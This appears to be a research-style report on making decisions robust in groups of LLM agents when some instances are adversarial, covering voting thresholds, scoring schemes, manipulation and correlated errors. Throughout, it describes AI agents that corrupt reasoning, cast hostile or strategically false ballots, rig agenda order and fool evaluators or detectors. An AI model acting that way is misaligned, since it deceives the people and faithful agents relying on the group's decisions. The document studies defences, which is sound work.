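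The samples are small, so even ten successes in ten trials are compatible with a true success rate of only about 70%. The results without trimming are also noisy. With two adversaries, groups succeeded in 40% of trials lasting 10 rounds, 70% of those lasting 20 and 20% of those lasting 30. The benefit of trimming is large and consistent enough to show despite this noise, at least against adversaries who push toward extreme values. The benefit was much smaller on an incomplete but dense network, where groups mostly succeeded without trimming as long as they met the theoretical condition.

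### Scoring answers

To trim answers that have no natural order, a group needs some other way to rank them. Lee and colleagues rank answers by quality. In their method, Self-Anchored Consensus, each agent first answers the question alone and then repeats four steps:

1. It sends its current answer to its neighbours in the network.
2. It scores every answer it receives, as well as its own, by asking its own model how likely the answer is to be correct.
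3. Among the answers that score below its own, it discards the F lowest, where F is the number of bad neighbours it is prepared for. If fewer than F score below its own, it discards all of those.
4. It shows its model the remaining answers with their scores, and asks for an improved answer.

With seven agents and six rounds, this takes 91 model calls per question. The important choice is in step 2, where a sender has no influence over its own score. An earlier method weighted answers by the confidence each sender reported, so an adversary could gain the most weight by reporting complete confidence.

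Lee and colleagues tested a group of four stronger agents, two weaker ones and one adversary on 100 mathematics problems. With the new method, most of the faithful agents reached the right answer on 78–79% of the problems, compared with 38–49% under the earlier method. The stronger agents had scored about as well before any discussion, so the method mainly protected them from being misled. In a test on 500 problems with small Qwen models, it also raised the weaker agents' accuracy from 42–44% to 55–60%.

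The most demanding test in the Self-Anchored Consensus paper used GPT-5.6-sol, a much stronger model, on competition mathematics, with four faithful agents and three adversaries. The faithful agents' accuracy fell from 100% to 10% under the earlier method, but only to 93% under Self-Anchored Consensus. Discussion can help only if some faithful agents start out wrong, and here all four had the right answer before it began, so a simple majority vote on the first answers would have been right every time.

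Three adversaries among seven agents is more than the one-third rule allows, but this doesn't contradict the rule, because the agents can check the mathematics as well as exchange messages, and they don't have to end up with identical answers. Lee and colleagues prove that, on a well-connected network, every answer an agent keeps scores at least as high as the lowest-scoring answer from a reliable agent. The value of that guarantee depends on how accurate the scores are, and they acknowledge that an overconfident agent may give correct answers low scores, discard them and stay wrong. Their adversaries were also fairly crude, since they replayed answers from a weaker model and did not craft errors to fool the scorer.

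*Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (Jo, 2025) describes DecentLLMs, a system in which workers answer a question without talking to each other. Evaluators then give each answer up to 20 points on each of five criteria, such as whether it contradicts known facts or contains faulty logic. They exchange their scores and combine them by taking the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the evaluators' sets of scores. The answer with the highest combined score wins. The system needs no leader, so an adversary can't stall the group by becoming leader.

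DecentLLMs answered 71 of 100 multiple-choice questions correctly. Jo compares this with 64 for a system that accepts a leader's answer once two-thirds vote for it, and 50 for one that requires a majority. Jo got these two figures by assuming that the leader would offer a mediocre answer, ranked just high enough to pass, instead of by running real votes. The comparison therefore shows what a group can lose by accepting the first passable proposal, and a group with better leaders would lose less.

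The scores were unreliable. In one of Jo's examples, the winning answer was correct, but one wrong answer received a combined score of 83 out of 100, while one correct answer received only 56. Two of the eight honest evaluators gave that wrong answer full marks. Jo then added hostile evaluators who gave an adversary's answer 100 and every other answer zero. The adversary's answer lost when there were six hostile evaluators but won when there were seven, even though the eight honest evaluators were still a majority.

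This is possible because the honest evaluators' scores differ. Their eight sets of scores partly offset one another, while the adversaries' seven identical sets all pull the median toward the same point. Jo observes that the method could be vulnerable even earlier if the adversaries' answers looked better. In these tests, those answers contained inserted advertisements and altered figures, which a competent evaluator should notice.

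Both systems need a way to score answers that is more reliable than the answers. Such scoring is plausible for arithmetic, where checking a solution is often easier than finding one, and for software with good tests. It is much less plausible when the compute group must choose between testing and new features, because each member's scores would mostly reflect its preferences and so amount to another vote.

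### When the decision is a text

The classical protocols compare values exactly. If ten faithful instances each write a plan for Monday, they may produce ten different texts that mean the same thing, and a program that compares the texts will find no agreement. One remedy is to ask a model whether the answers match, though the group then has to trust that model. The "consensus judge" in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) treats abbreviations and different phrasings as agreement, but not answers that name a different date or person.

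Another remedy is to measure how similar the texts are. In *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents*, Xu and Ounis (2026) had groups of ten agents, two of them adversaries, decide whether evidence supported a climate claim. Each agent gave a verdict and its reasons. Among the agents that gave the most common verdict, the protocol looked for at least five whose texts were close in meaning and issued a signed certificate for them. A separate model converted each text into a vector, and the protocol measured closeness by the angles between vectors.

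This failed because faithful agents explain themselves so differently. In a pilot with ten claims, the typical faithful text lay about 30 degrees from the centre of the faithful group, but a tenth of the faithful texts lay more than 57 degrees away. The adversaries supported the same verdict as most faithful agents and cited real evidence, but corrupted the reasoning, for example by stretching a finding to a longer period. Their texts typically lay between 33 and 49 degrees from the same centre, depending on the type of attack. A limit loose enough to admit 90% of the faithful texts would therefore admit most of the corrupted ones. The protocol's actual limit was 37 degrees, and corrupted reasoning got into all ten certified decisions.

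Xu and Ounis got better results with a much simpler check, which compares the words in each text with those that most of the other agents used. At a setting that wrongly flagged 5% of faithful texts, this check caught 38–80% of the corrupted ones, while the angle method caught at most 8%. Adversaries told to imitate the faithful agents' vocabulary were only slightly harder to detect. Xu and Ounis did not test adversaries who knew how the check worked, and such an adversary could copy the others' words wholesale. The check also can't detect an unsupported claim when ten faithful agents all make it.

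Restricting what agents could write made the largest difference. When Xu and Ounis asked for answers of at most six words instead of a paragraph, the typical distance between a faithful answer and the centre fell from about 25 degrees to 1, while the corrupted answers stayed at nearly 40. The test covered only eight claims and used cruder attacks. Faithful answers this short are also nearly identical, so a program can compare them word for word instead of measuring distances. The compute group would be wise to vote on a form with ten numbers that add up to 1,000, and to leave the reasons out of the part that has to match.

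A decision can receive a valid certificate even when most faithful members disagree with it. On one claim, five of the eight faithful agents found the evidence insufficient and three thought it supported the claim. Both adversaries voted with the three, which tied the vote at five to five. The protocol resolves ties in favour of "support", so it certified the view of the faithful minority. The two adversaries made up a fifth of the group, well within the one-third limit.

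Xu and Ounis found this flaw in their own protocol and fixed it by leaving ties undecided. The winning verdict is certain to be the most common one among faithful agents only if its lead exceeds the number of adversaries, which here means a lead of at least three votes. With that requirement, the group decided 72% of the claims, down from 90%.

### Stronger models

Most of these failures come from small or older models. The 14-billion-weight version of Qwen3 did much better than the smaller one, so the strongest models may play the number game almost perfectly. The GPT-5.6-sol experiment appears to be the only published test of an agreement protocol with adversaries among agents of about that strength, and it measured whether answers to mathematics problems were correct, not whether agents could agree on an arbitrary value. No such tests appear to exist for GPT-6, Claude Fable 5 or Gemini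 4.

The evidence is better for strong models without adversaries. Gao (2026), in *Measuring Consensus in AI Agent Networks*, gave each member of a group one private fact about next week's workload. The members then spent ten rounds revising their estimates of how many workers each of three jobs would need. A group succeeded if, for every job, its median estimate was within one worker of the right answer and its members' estimates were within one worker of each other. When four members could explain their estimates, groups running on GPT-5.6 and Claude models succeeded in 220 of 240 runs.

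In a harder version, six members received facts that overlapped, including two descriptions of the same contract and another contract that had been cancelled. The success rate fell to 92 of 240 runs and depended heavily on the model. Claude Sonnet 5.5 succeeded in all 40 of its runs and Claude Opus 5.5 in 38, but GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in only 5. In 72 runs, the group's median was right but its members still disagreed. These results may understate what the models can do, because Gao set them to low reasoning effort and never asked them to agree.

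Success depended heavily on the explanations. When the four members in the easier task could send only their estimates, they succeeded in 8 of 240 runs, although each could in principle have worked out the others' facts from the numbers. Limiting members to numbers makes trimming possible and gives an adversary fewer ways to mislead the faithful members, but it can withhold information those members need to find the right answer.

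## Can a voting rule stop a hostile or strategic minority?

Even with a reliable count, the compute group has to decide how many yes votes a proposal needs. Suppose the ten instances vote on one proposal at a time and all see the same ten votes. If a proposal fails, last week's division of the hours stays in force.

The passing threshold q should be high enough that every proposal that passes has the support of a majority of the faithful members (safety), and low enough that the faithful members can pass any proposal they all want (liveness).

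For safety, the worst case is that all f adversaries vote yes. A proposal that passes with exactly q votes then has only q − f votes from faithful members. Those votes must be a majority of the n − f faithful members, so q − f > (n − f)/2, which means q > (n + f)/2. For liveness, the worst case is that all the adversaries vote no. Only the n − f faithful votes are then available, so q can be at most n − f.

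Both conditions can hold only if (n + f)/2 is less than n − f, which simplifies to n > 3f. For a group of ten, the limits are:

| Adversaries | Lowest safe threshold | Highest threshold the faithful members can reach alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 10 |
| 1 | 6 | 9 |
| 2 | 7 | 8 |
| 3 | 7 | 7 |
| 4 | 8 | 6 |

A threshold of seven works against up to three adversaries, so the group doesn't need to know exactly how many there are. With a simple majority of six, three adversaries could join three of the seven faithful members and outvote the other four.

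No threshold works against four adversaries. If the group requires eight votes, the adversaries can veto everything. If it requires six, they can pass a proposal by winning over only two of the six faithful members. Keeping the threshold at seven would lose both guarantees, since the faithful members couldn't pass anything alone and the adversaries could pass a proposal that only half of the faithful members support.

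This is the same one-third limit that applies to Byzantine agreement without signatures, but signatures can't relax it when the votes themselves are hostile. The overlap between sets of voters connects the two limits. Any two sets of q voters share at least 2q − n members, and requiring that overlap to exceed f again gives q > (n + f)/2.

A group with four adversaries could accept a weaker form of safety, in which every passed proposal has at least one faithful supporter. Then q only has to be greater than f, so a threshold of six is enough. The adversaries couldn't pass a proposal alone, but they could pass one by misleading just two faithful members.

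### The advantage of the status quo

Shahaf, Shapiro and Talmon (2019), in *Sybil-Resilient Reality-Aware Social Choice*, derived the same threshold for online communities with fake accounts. The threshold is half of all votes plus half the share that the attackers control, and they show that anything lower is unsafe. They also calculated what share of the genuine voters must agree to change anything when every attacker votes no. That share is about 61% if attackers hold a tenth of the votes, and if they hold a third, even unanimous agreement among genuine voters isn't enough.

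With a threshold of seven and three adversaries, all seven faithful members of the compute group must vote yes to pass a proposal the adversaries oppose. If instance 3, one of the faithful members, objects because of something it read in the crash log, the proposal fails.

The adversaries may be content if nothing passes. If last week's division gave 300 hours to instance 7, an adversary, it can keep them as long as every change is blocked. The group could reduce this advantage by letting each division expire after a week and giving every instance 100 hours unless a new division passes. Because a threshold favors the default, the group should choose the default as carefully as it chooses q.

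A hostile minority is harder to stop when honest members don't vote. *Sybil-Resilient Social Choice with Partial Participation* (Meir, Shapiro and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with five voters, two of them attackers. The three honest voters all want to keep the status quo, but two of them don't vote, so the change passes by two votes to one. One remedy is to add imaginary votes for the status quo. Adding two in this example would let the status quo win by three votes to two. Meir and colleagues prove that no other rule gives a better trade-off between safety and liveness if any of the honest voters may be absent.

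The compute group can get similar protection by requiring seven yes votes however many members vote, instead of 70% of the votes cast. Under the 70% rule, if three faithful members were absent, five votes would be enough, so three adversaries would need only two faithful supporters. But requiring seven votes makes each absence count as a no, so if three adversaries vote no, the group can't pass anything while even one faithful instance is busy with a long test.

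### Three or more options

A voting rule is strategyproof if no voter can ever gain by misreporting its preferences. Majority voting between two options is strategyproof, but this property is very hard to achieve with three or more options.

Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, proved that it is impossible for almost any rule a group would want to use, and Mark Satterthwaite published an independent proof in 1975. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies under these conditions:

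- Voters submit rankings, and may rank the options in any order.
- The rule always selects exactly one winner, without using chance.
- At least three different options can win, given suitable ballots.

Any such rule either can be manipulated or has a dictator, a voter whose favourite among the possible winners always wins. A rule can be manipulated if, in at least one situation, some voter gets a result it prefers by submitting a false ranking. The theorem doesn't hold for two options and doesn't cover rules that use chance (Endriss, 2023, *Strategic Manipulation in Voting*, lecture slides).

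The Borda count shows how manipulation works. With three options, each ballot gives two points to its first choice, one to its second and none to its third. Suppose five instances are choosing among plans A, B and C. Three rank them A, B, C and two rank them B, A, C. Plan A wins, but the two who prefer B can change that by falsely ranking A last:

| Plan | Points with sincere ballots | Points if the two report B, C, A |
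|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 6 |
| B | 7 | 7 |
| C | 0 | 2 |

The theorem concerns a single voter, but two voters act together in this example. If only one had changed its ballot, A and B would have tied at seven points, and B would have won under a rule that breaks ties in its favour.

### Strategic voting is different from sabotage

The two instances that ranked A last wanted B to win. Self-interested members vote this way when it benefits them, and even a faithful member might if it was convinced that B was better for the project. But an adversary may vote in a way that leaves it worse off.

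Strategic voting by self-interested members can still produce the outcome an adversary wants. *AI's War on Manipulation* (Faliszewski and Procaccia, 2010) describes an election in which so many voters misreport their preferences that the least popular option wins. The same could happen in the compute group with a single adversary. Suppose five self-interested instances prefer A, then B, then C, while four prefer B, then A, then C. To hurt the other side's favourite, the five submit A, C, B and the four submit B, C, A. The adversary submits C, B, A. With two points for each first place and one for each second, C wins with 11 points to 10 for A and 9 for B, although nine of the ten members consider it the worst plan. If those nine had voted sincerely, C would have received only two points.

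A strategyproof rule would give the nine no reason to misreport their preferences, but it would not restrain the adversary, whose hostile ballot may be sincere. Passing thresholds protect against adversaries because they are derived on the assumption that adversaries may vote in any way. A group with both strategic and hostile members therefore needs both defences.

Strategyproofness also doesn't ensure that members vote honestly. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) notes that people in laboratory experiments sometimes misreport their preferences even when honesty is their best strategy, perhaps because they don't recognise or trust it. Language models may have the same difficulty. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) found that some models bid more truthfully than others in a sealed-bid auction designed to make truthful bids optimal.

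### Choosing the middle number

One way around the theorem is to limit the preferences members can have. Suppose the group is deciding how many hours to reserve for testing. Suppose also that each instance has a favourite number and likes other numbers less the further they are from it in either direction. The group can then adopt the median, which is the middle number when the votes are sorted from lowest to highest.

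If the median vote is 300 and instance 4 wants 150, it can't gain by exaggerating. Its vote is already below the median, so lowering that vote to zero changes nothing, and raising it above 300 could only move the result further from 150. The same reasoning applies to members who want more than 300.

Using the median also limits how far adversaries can move the result. Suppose the seven faithful members want 100, 150, 200, 250, 300, 350 and 400 hours, and the group currently reserves 200. If three adversaries all vote for 1,000, the two middle numbers are 300 and 350. Shahaf and colleagues choose the one closer to the current value, which is 300. If the adversaries all vote for zero, the middle numbers are 150 and 200, and the result is 200. The faithful members' own median is 250, so the adversaries can move the result by 50 hours either way. As long as faithful members are a majority, the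 median stays within the range of their votes, even with four adversaries in a group of ten.

That range may be wide, so Shahaf and colleagues also propose a stricter rule. If the median is above the current value, the group discards the highest votes, one for each possible adversary, and takes the median again. When the adversaries vote for 1,000, this lowers the result from 300 to 250. If the median is below the current value, the group discards the lowest votes instead. The rule never moves the value further than the median faithful member wants, but adversaries can still delay changes by voting for zero, which can hold the group at 200.

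However, few of the group's decisions have options that can be ordered along a line. Dividing 1,000 hours among ten instances requires ten numbers, and if the group takes the median for each instance separately, the results may not add up to 1,000. If every instance asks for all 1,000 hours for itself, each instance gets nine votes for zero and one for 1,000, so every median is zero.

The group also needs to know each member's favourite number exactly. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) uses medians to combine people's preferences when training a model. The method is only approximately strategyproof when an algorithm estimates those preferences from data, because estimation errors can sometimes let people benefit from misreporting. A program that inferred an instance's favourite number from a paragraph of text might have the same problem, which the group could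 avoid by asking each instance for a number.

### Drawing lots

Another way around the theorem is to use chance. *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance* (Gibbard, 1977) describes a strategyproof rule that draws one ballot at random and adopts its first choice. No voter has a reason to lie, since its ballot matters only if it is drawn, and then its first choice wins. A second strategyproof rule draws two options at random and holds a majority vote between them. Flipping a coin to choose between the two rules is also strategyproof.

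Gibbard called these examples unattractive and proved that nothing much better exists. Every strategyproof rule of this kind is a lottery over simpler rules, each of which either depends on only one voter's ballot or has only two possible outcomes. If there are at least three options, and the group also requires that an option never win when every voter prefers the same alternative to it, the only strategyproof rules left pick a voter at random, with fixed probabilities, and adopt that voter's favourite.

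For the compute group, drawing one ballot at random gives three adversaries a 30% chance of choosing the division each Monday. Over ten weeks, the chance that they get to choose at least once is about 97%. Drawing two plans limits them more, because a faithful majority can reject the worse of the two. But if two of four plans are terrible, there is a one-in-six chance that the draw leaves only those two. Both methods also need someone to conduct the draw, and an adversary in that role would rig it.

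Strategyproof lotteries can also fail to select an option with broad support. A Condorcet winner is an option that would beat every other in a two-way majority vote. Gibbard's result implies that no strategyproof lottery always selects the Condorcet winner when there is one, as Brandt, Lederer and Romen note in *Relaxed Notions of Condorcet-Consistency and Efficiency for Strategyproof Social Decision Schemes*.

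### Making manipulation hard to compute

Since every acceptable rule can be manipulated in some situation, researchers have looked for rules that make it hard for voters to find a false ballot that helps them. Faliszewski and Procaccia survey more than two decades of this work. One possibility is instant-runoff voting, which repeatedly eliminates the option with the fewest first-choice votes and transfers those ballots to their next choice. Ranking a rival last may have no effect, or it may change the order of elimination in a way that is hard to predict.

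The proofs that manipulation is hard to compute concern worst cases in large elections, but the compute group is small. *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, 2026) notes that five options allow only 120 rankings, so a program can try them all. Three adversaries working together have about 1.7 million combinations of ballots, which a computer can still check quickly. A more complicated rule would mainly make it harder for the faithful members to understand how the winner was chosen.

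A manipulator also needs to know how the others will vote, so limiting that information may be a better defence. Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit (2024), in *Learning to Manipulate under Limited Information*, trained more than 100,000 neural networks to manipulate eight voting rules with different amounts of information. According to a summary by Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, the networks learned to exploit the Borda count fairly easily but had trouble with instant-runoff voting.

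That protection may not last against language-model agents. An agent that can write code can run the exhaustive search. If it is a copy of the other members, it can also estimate their ballots by considering how it would vote if it had their instructions. Keeping ballots secret until everyone has voted would at least force it to guess the other votes. The members could still publish the ballots afterwards so everyone can check the count.

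### Who sets the agenda

An adversary may not need a vote if it can choose the order of the questions. Suppose nine faithful instances are divided equally over whether to spend the spare hours on testing, features or security:

- Three prefer testing, then features, then security.
- Three prefer features, then security, then testing.
- Three prefer security, then testing, then features.

Testing beats features, features beat security, and security beats testing, each by six votes to three. This is a Condorcet cycle. If the tenth instance, an adversary, has no vote but sets the order of the votes, it can pick the winner even when every vote is honest and counted correctly. To get testing, it first puts features against security. Features win, then lose to testing. To get security, it starts with testing against features. Testing wins, then loses to security.

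An agenda setter can also split the options into two groups, hold a vote in each, and send the two winners to a final. *Strategic Partitioning and Manipulability in Two-Round Elections* (2026) analyses the case where the setter must choose the groups before seeing any votes. An obvious tactic is to put the two strongest rivals of a favoured option in the same group, so that only one can reach the final.

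Shahaf and colleagues offer a defence against an adversary who manipulates the voting order. Only proposals that beat the status quo by the safe threshold enter the contest, and every later vote uses the same threshold. At the end, the winner must also beat any remaining proposals it has not yet faced. In the example, every plan loses to one of the others, so the adversary can no longer pick the winner by choosing the order, but the group adopts no plan and keeps the status quo.

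Another option is to remove the agenda setter. In *Propose or Vote* (2025), each member either makes a proposal or votes, and the procedure selects the Condorcet winner in one round of voting. This result assumes that each member has a favourite point on a line and that the distribution of those points is public knowledge. A compute group with hidden adversaries doesn't know that distribution.

The members could instead rank all the options. Melnyk, Wang and Wattenhofer (2018), in *Byzantine Preferential Voting*, give a protocol that lets faithful members agree on a complete ranking without a trusted counter, as long as fewer than a third of the members are adversaries. If all the faithful members rank one option above another, the final ranking does too. But where they disagree, a temporary leader's ranking can decide the order, and that leader may be an adversary. In the cycle above, the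 faithful members aren't unanimous about any pair of options, so the guarantee would not apply.

Even the layout of the ballot can affect how language models vote. In *LLM Voting*, Yang, Dailisan and colleagues (2024) had 180 simulated voters choose among 24 city projects. When they reversed the order of the list, the collective ranking by LLaMA-2 voters became slightly negatively correlated with the original. GPT-4 was more stable, but reversing the project numbers moved some of its lowest-ranked projects up. The individual voters gave convincing reasons for their choices, so the problem was visible only in the totals. Both models are now old, but the compute group could easily guard against the problem by showing each member the options in a different random order.

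### Language models as voters

Published experiments on language models as voters have mostly examined the models' errors and biases. *Generative AI voting* (2026), a study of AI assistants that represent people who don't vote, concludes in its title that "fair collective choice is resilient to LLM biases and inconsistencies". An attack is harder to withstand than a bias because an adversary can choose the error that does the most damage.

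The same limitation affects an early comparison of voting rules. Zhao, Wang and Peng (2024), in *An Electoral Approach to Diversify LLM-based Multi-Agent Collective Decision-Making*, surveyed 52 multi-agent systems and found that most either let one agent decide or used plurality voting, in which the option with the most first-choice votes wins. They built a voting module, GEDI, to test several alternatives on multiple-choice questions. Groups of ten agents, all running on the same model, ranked the answers without discussing them.

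With GPT-4, picking one agent's ballot at random gave the right answer to 75.6% of the questions in MMLU, a test covering many academic subjects. Plurality voting raised this to 82.5%, and five more elaborate ranking rules all scored 81.9%. For many of the other models, voting raised accuracy by less than one percentage point. The choice of ranking rule made little difference, as expected when the voters are copies with the same strengths and weaknesses.

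Zhao and colleagues also let a leader read the ten ballots and decide. With GPT-4 as the leader, accuracy was 82.1%, about the same as with plurality voting. When the leader received random ballots instead, accuracy fell to 70.9% for GPT-4 and from 64.7% to 36.9% for the older GPT-3.5. A group that already has the ballots gains little by asking a model to interpret them, and doing so gives an adversary another member to mislead.

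Most of the voting rules held up until four of the ten agents were unreliable. But the unreliable agents voted at random, so their errors were spread over all the answers. Suppose four of the six reliable agents choose the right answer and two choose the same wrong one. If the four random votes are divided evenly among four possible answers, the right answer wins five votes to three. If four adversaries instead all vote for that wrong answer, it wins six to four. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of how many adversaries these rules can withstand.

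Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues have designed a suitable test of strategic voting but have not yet reported results for any language model. Their benchmark contains 600 elections, each with five voters, one of which is the model being tested. The model receives its own true ranking, the other four ballots and the voting rule. In half the elections, the model could get a better result by casting a false ballot.

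The published scores cover only baselines. An always-sincere voter finds none of the profitable false ballots, a voter that submits random valid ballots finds them in 22% of the elections where they exist, and a program that checks every ballot finds them all. The random voter also submits false ballots in 93% of the elections where it has nothing to gain.

The planned experiment would give each model four versions of the instructions. One asks for a sincere vote, another asks for the best possible winner, a third stresses honest voting, and a fourth describes the model as an expert in voting theory. Comparing the results could help distinguish models that can't find a lie that would help them from models that can but choose not to use it. However, the plan limits each answer to 256 tokens (words or parts of words), which leaves little room to examine 120 ballots. A model that failed under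 that limit might still succeed as an agent with time to think and a program to search the ballots.

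## Does a majority of copies of one model protect against error and attack?

Some of the compute group's votes are about facts. Suppose the members have to decide whether a job will finish by Friday on 200 hours. Instance 10 is busy with a test, so nine members vote, and the majority wins. If each member is right 70% of the time, the majority can be right about 90% of the time.

The Marquis de Condorcet published the theorem behind this figure in 1785. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains, it concerns a vote between a right answer and a wrong one, and makes two assumptions. The competence assumption is that every voter has the same probability p of being right, and that p is more than one-half. The independence assumption is that learning whether one voter is right tells us nothing about whether the others are. If both hold, then among groups with an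 odd number of voters, larger groups are more likely to be right, and the probability approaches certainty as the group grows. For n voters, it is the sum of

C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)

over every k from (n + 1)/2 to n, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k voters out of n. With nine voters at 70%, the probability is 17.2% for exactly five right votes, 26.7% each for six and seven, 15.6% for eight and 4.0% for nine. The total is about 90%.

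That figure is an average over close and lopsided votes. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) gives the probability that a majority is right after a vote with margin d: 1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)^d), where p is the probability that a single member is right. If the compute group splits five to four, the majority is right only 70% of the time, the same as a single member. If all nine agree, the probability is more than 99.9%.

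Now suppose some of the nine are adversaries who know the right answer and always vote against it. The group still needs five right votes, which can only come from the faithful members. The last column of the table shows a group of 99 with the same share of adversaries.

| Adversaries among nine | Faithful members who must be right | Majority of nine is right | Majority of 99 is right |
|---|---|---|---|
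| 0 | 5 of 9 | 90% | over 99% |
| 1 | 5 of 8 | 81% | over 99% |
| 2 | 5 of 7 | 65% | 86% |
| 3 | 5 of 6 | 42% | 19% |
| 4 | 5 of 5 | 17% | under 1% |

Two adversaries are enough to make the vote less reliable than asking one faithful member. Enlarging the group makes the vote more reliable if two-ninths of the members are adversaries, but less reliable if a third are.

Let a be the share of adversaries and p the accuracy of the faithful members. In a very large group, the share of right votes is almost exactly (1 − a)p. The majority is right if this exceeds one-half, so a must be less than 1 − 1/(2p). That limit is about 29% at 70% accuracy and about 17% at 60%. It reaches one-third only when the faithful members are right 75% of the time. A very large group with 30% adversaries and 70% accuracy could satisfy the one-third rule, agree perfectly on who voted for what, and still almost always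 choose the wrong answer.

The same limit applies to members who copy a leader. If the leader is wrong, its followers vote as adversaries would, so in a large group their share must stay below 1 − 1/(2p). *Bridging Dependence* (2026) relates this kind of influence to standard measures of correlation between voters.

### When copies make the same mistakes

Secret ballots stop members from copying each other's votes, but they don't make the votes independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that common causes still influence voters who never interact, such as shared evidence, concepts and distractions. Copies of one model also share the same weights, and those in the compute group read the same project documentation.

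Shared errors limit how accurate a majority vote can be. Suppose that with probability c, all the copies give the same answer, which is right with probability p. Otherwise they vote independently, each still right with probability p, and the majority is right with probability M. The group's accuracy is then cp + (1 − c)M. With nine copies, p = 70% and c = 50%, M is about 90%, so the group's accuracy is about 80%. Adding more copies can bring M as close to 100% as we like, but the group's accuracy never gets above 85%, because all the copies are wrong together with probability c(1 − p), or 15%.

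Shared answers can help when there are many adversaries. If three of the nine copies are adversaries and the six faithful copies always give the same answer, the faithful copies outvote the adversaries and the group is right 70% of the time. If the six vote independently, their mistakes split the faithful vote and accuracy falls to 42%. So a group of identical copies is about as reliable as one faithful copy, provided the faithful ones are a majority. The vote protects against a few members that an attacker has compromised separately, but not against the model's own errors.

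Researchers often express correlation as an effective number of votes. For k voters whose errors have an average correlation of ρ, this number is k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ). *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) treats a correlated group as roughly equivalent to that many independent voters. The number stays below 1/ρ no matter how many voters are added, so with a correlation of 0.5, a thousand copies count as fewer than two independent votes. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) makes the same point about variance. If the correlation persists, the share of correct votes keeps varying from question to question, however many agents vote.

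This number is only a summary, because majorities in two groups with the same average correlation can differ in accuracy. In the simple model, the copies either all give the same answer or are each probably right. In reality, some questions mislead nearly everyone. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) allows for this by giving each question its own probability that a voter will answer it correctly. For three voters, the majority's accuracy in this model falls steadily from Condorcet's figure to that of a single voter as the correlation rises. The paper tested this on trading signals from language models, where the correlation was 0.96. Three signals were equivalent to 1.03 independent votes, and the majority was right 59.9% of the time, compared with 64.9% if the signals had been independent.

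### How much do models' errors overlap?

Voting among copies works well when the errors are random slips. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, asked five copies of a small model the same questions and took the most common answer. This raised average accuracy across seven tests from 72.1% to 76.9% for a Qwen model and from 62.0% to 72.4% for a Llama model. A single copy of the Qwen model was right about 81% of the time on both arithmetic and common-sense questions, but voting raised arithmetic to 99% and common sense only to 83%. Copies usually get different wrong answers when they slip in a calculation, but they give the same wrong answer when they share a misconception.

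Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, measured the overlap in programming, which is closer to the compute group's work. Twelve models wrote solutions to 224 problems, and the researchers simulated votes among the programs that passed a few basic tests. Voting among five programs from the same model achieved only 24% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, compared with 44% for programs from different models. Failures overlapped even more on edge cases, such as the largest permitted input.

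Nogueira and colleagues varied the instructions, asking for step-by-step reasoning and for unconventional solutions, but this made almost no difference, and the programs still failed on the same inputs. Giving ten copies different personalities is therefore unlikely to produce ten independent opinions. Giving them different evidence might do more, since these experiments changed how the models approached a problem but not the information they had about it.

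Different models also make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) analysed more than 350 models. On one leaderboard of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random choices among the wrong answers would have matched a third of the time. Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared wrong answers more often, and so did more accurate models.

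Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and the answer key was the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, so the nine were worth about 2.2 independent votes. Their majority was right on 72% of 1,000 questions, while Kohli calculated that independent voters with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94%. Errors were nearly as correlated between models from different families (0.39) as between models from the same family (0.44), and the three most correlated pairs were all from different families.

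The model in *Unanimously Bullish* closely fits these results. Given only Kohli's average accuracy of 67.5% and correlation of 0.39, it predicts a majority accuracy of 71%, with all nine models right on 29% of the questions and all nine wrong on 5%. Kohli observed 72%, 29% and 5%. When the nine models were unanimous, they were wrong 9% of the time, so the compute group can't treat a unanimous vote as near-proof.

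Some of this overlap may reflect disagreement between models and people about ambiguous sentences. But on questions where at least 80% of the people agreed, the nine models were still worth only 2.7 votes. More elaborate ways of combining the votes hardly helped. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation slightly.

The evidence conflicts on whether better models will make this problem worse. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models shared more of their wrong answers, while Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models failed in more distinctive ways. The two studies measured different things, since two programs can fail different tests for the same underlying reason. Kim and colleagues also counted only questions that both models got wrong, which for two strong models may mostly be misleading questions or ones with a faulty answer key. None of these studies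 covers the strongest current models, which should make fewer mistakes and so be wrong together less often, even if their remaining mistakes are just as correlated.

### Programs written independently

Software engineers faced this problem long before language models. In N-version programming, separate teams write the same program, and a voter runs all the versions and takes the majority output. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a simple missile-defence program without discussing it with each other. Each version had to pass 200 tests before the researchers ran it on a million more.

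The programs were individually very good, and six never failed. But two or more failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many as expected if they failed independently. On two inputs, eight of the 27 failed at once. Some errors came from similar gaps in knowledge. To check whether three points lie on a straight line, for example, more than one programmer tested for an angle of zero and forgot that 180 degrees also counts. Programs from different universities shared faults too.

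Knight and Leveson concluded that voting may be less reliable than the theory predicts, not that it is useless. They answered criticism from supporters of N-version programming in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, pointing out that the experiment had examined only one hypothesis, that failures are statistically independent.

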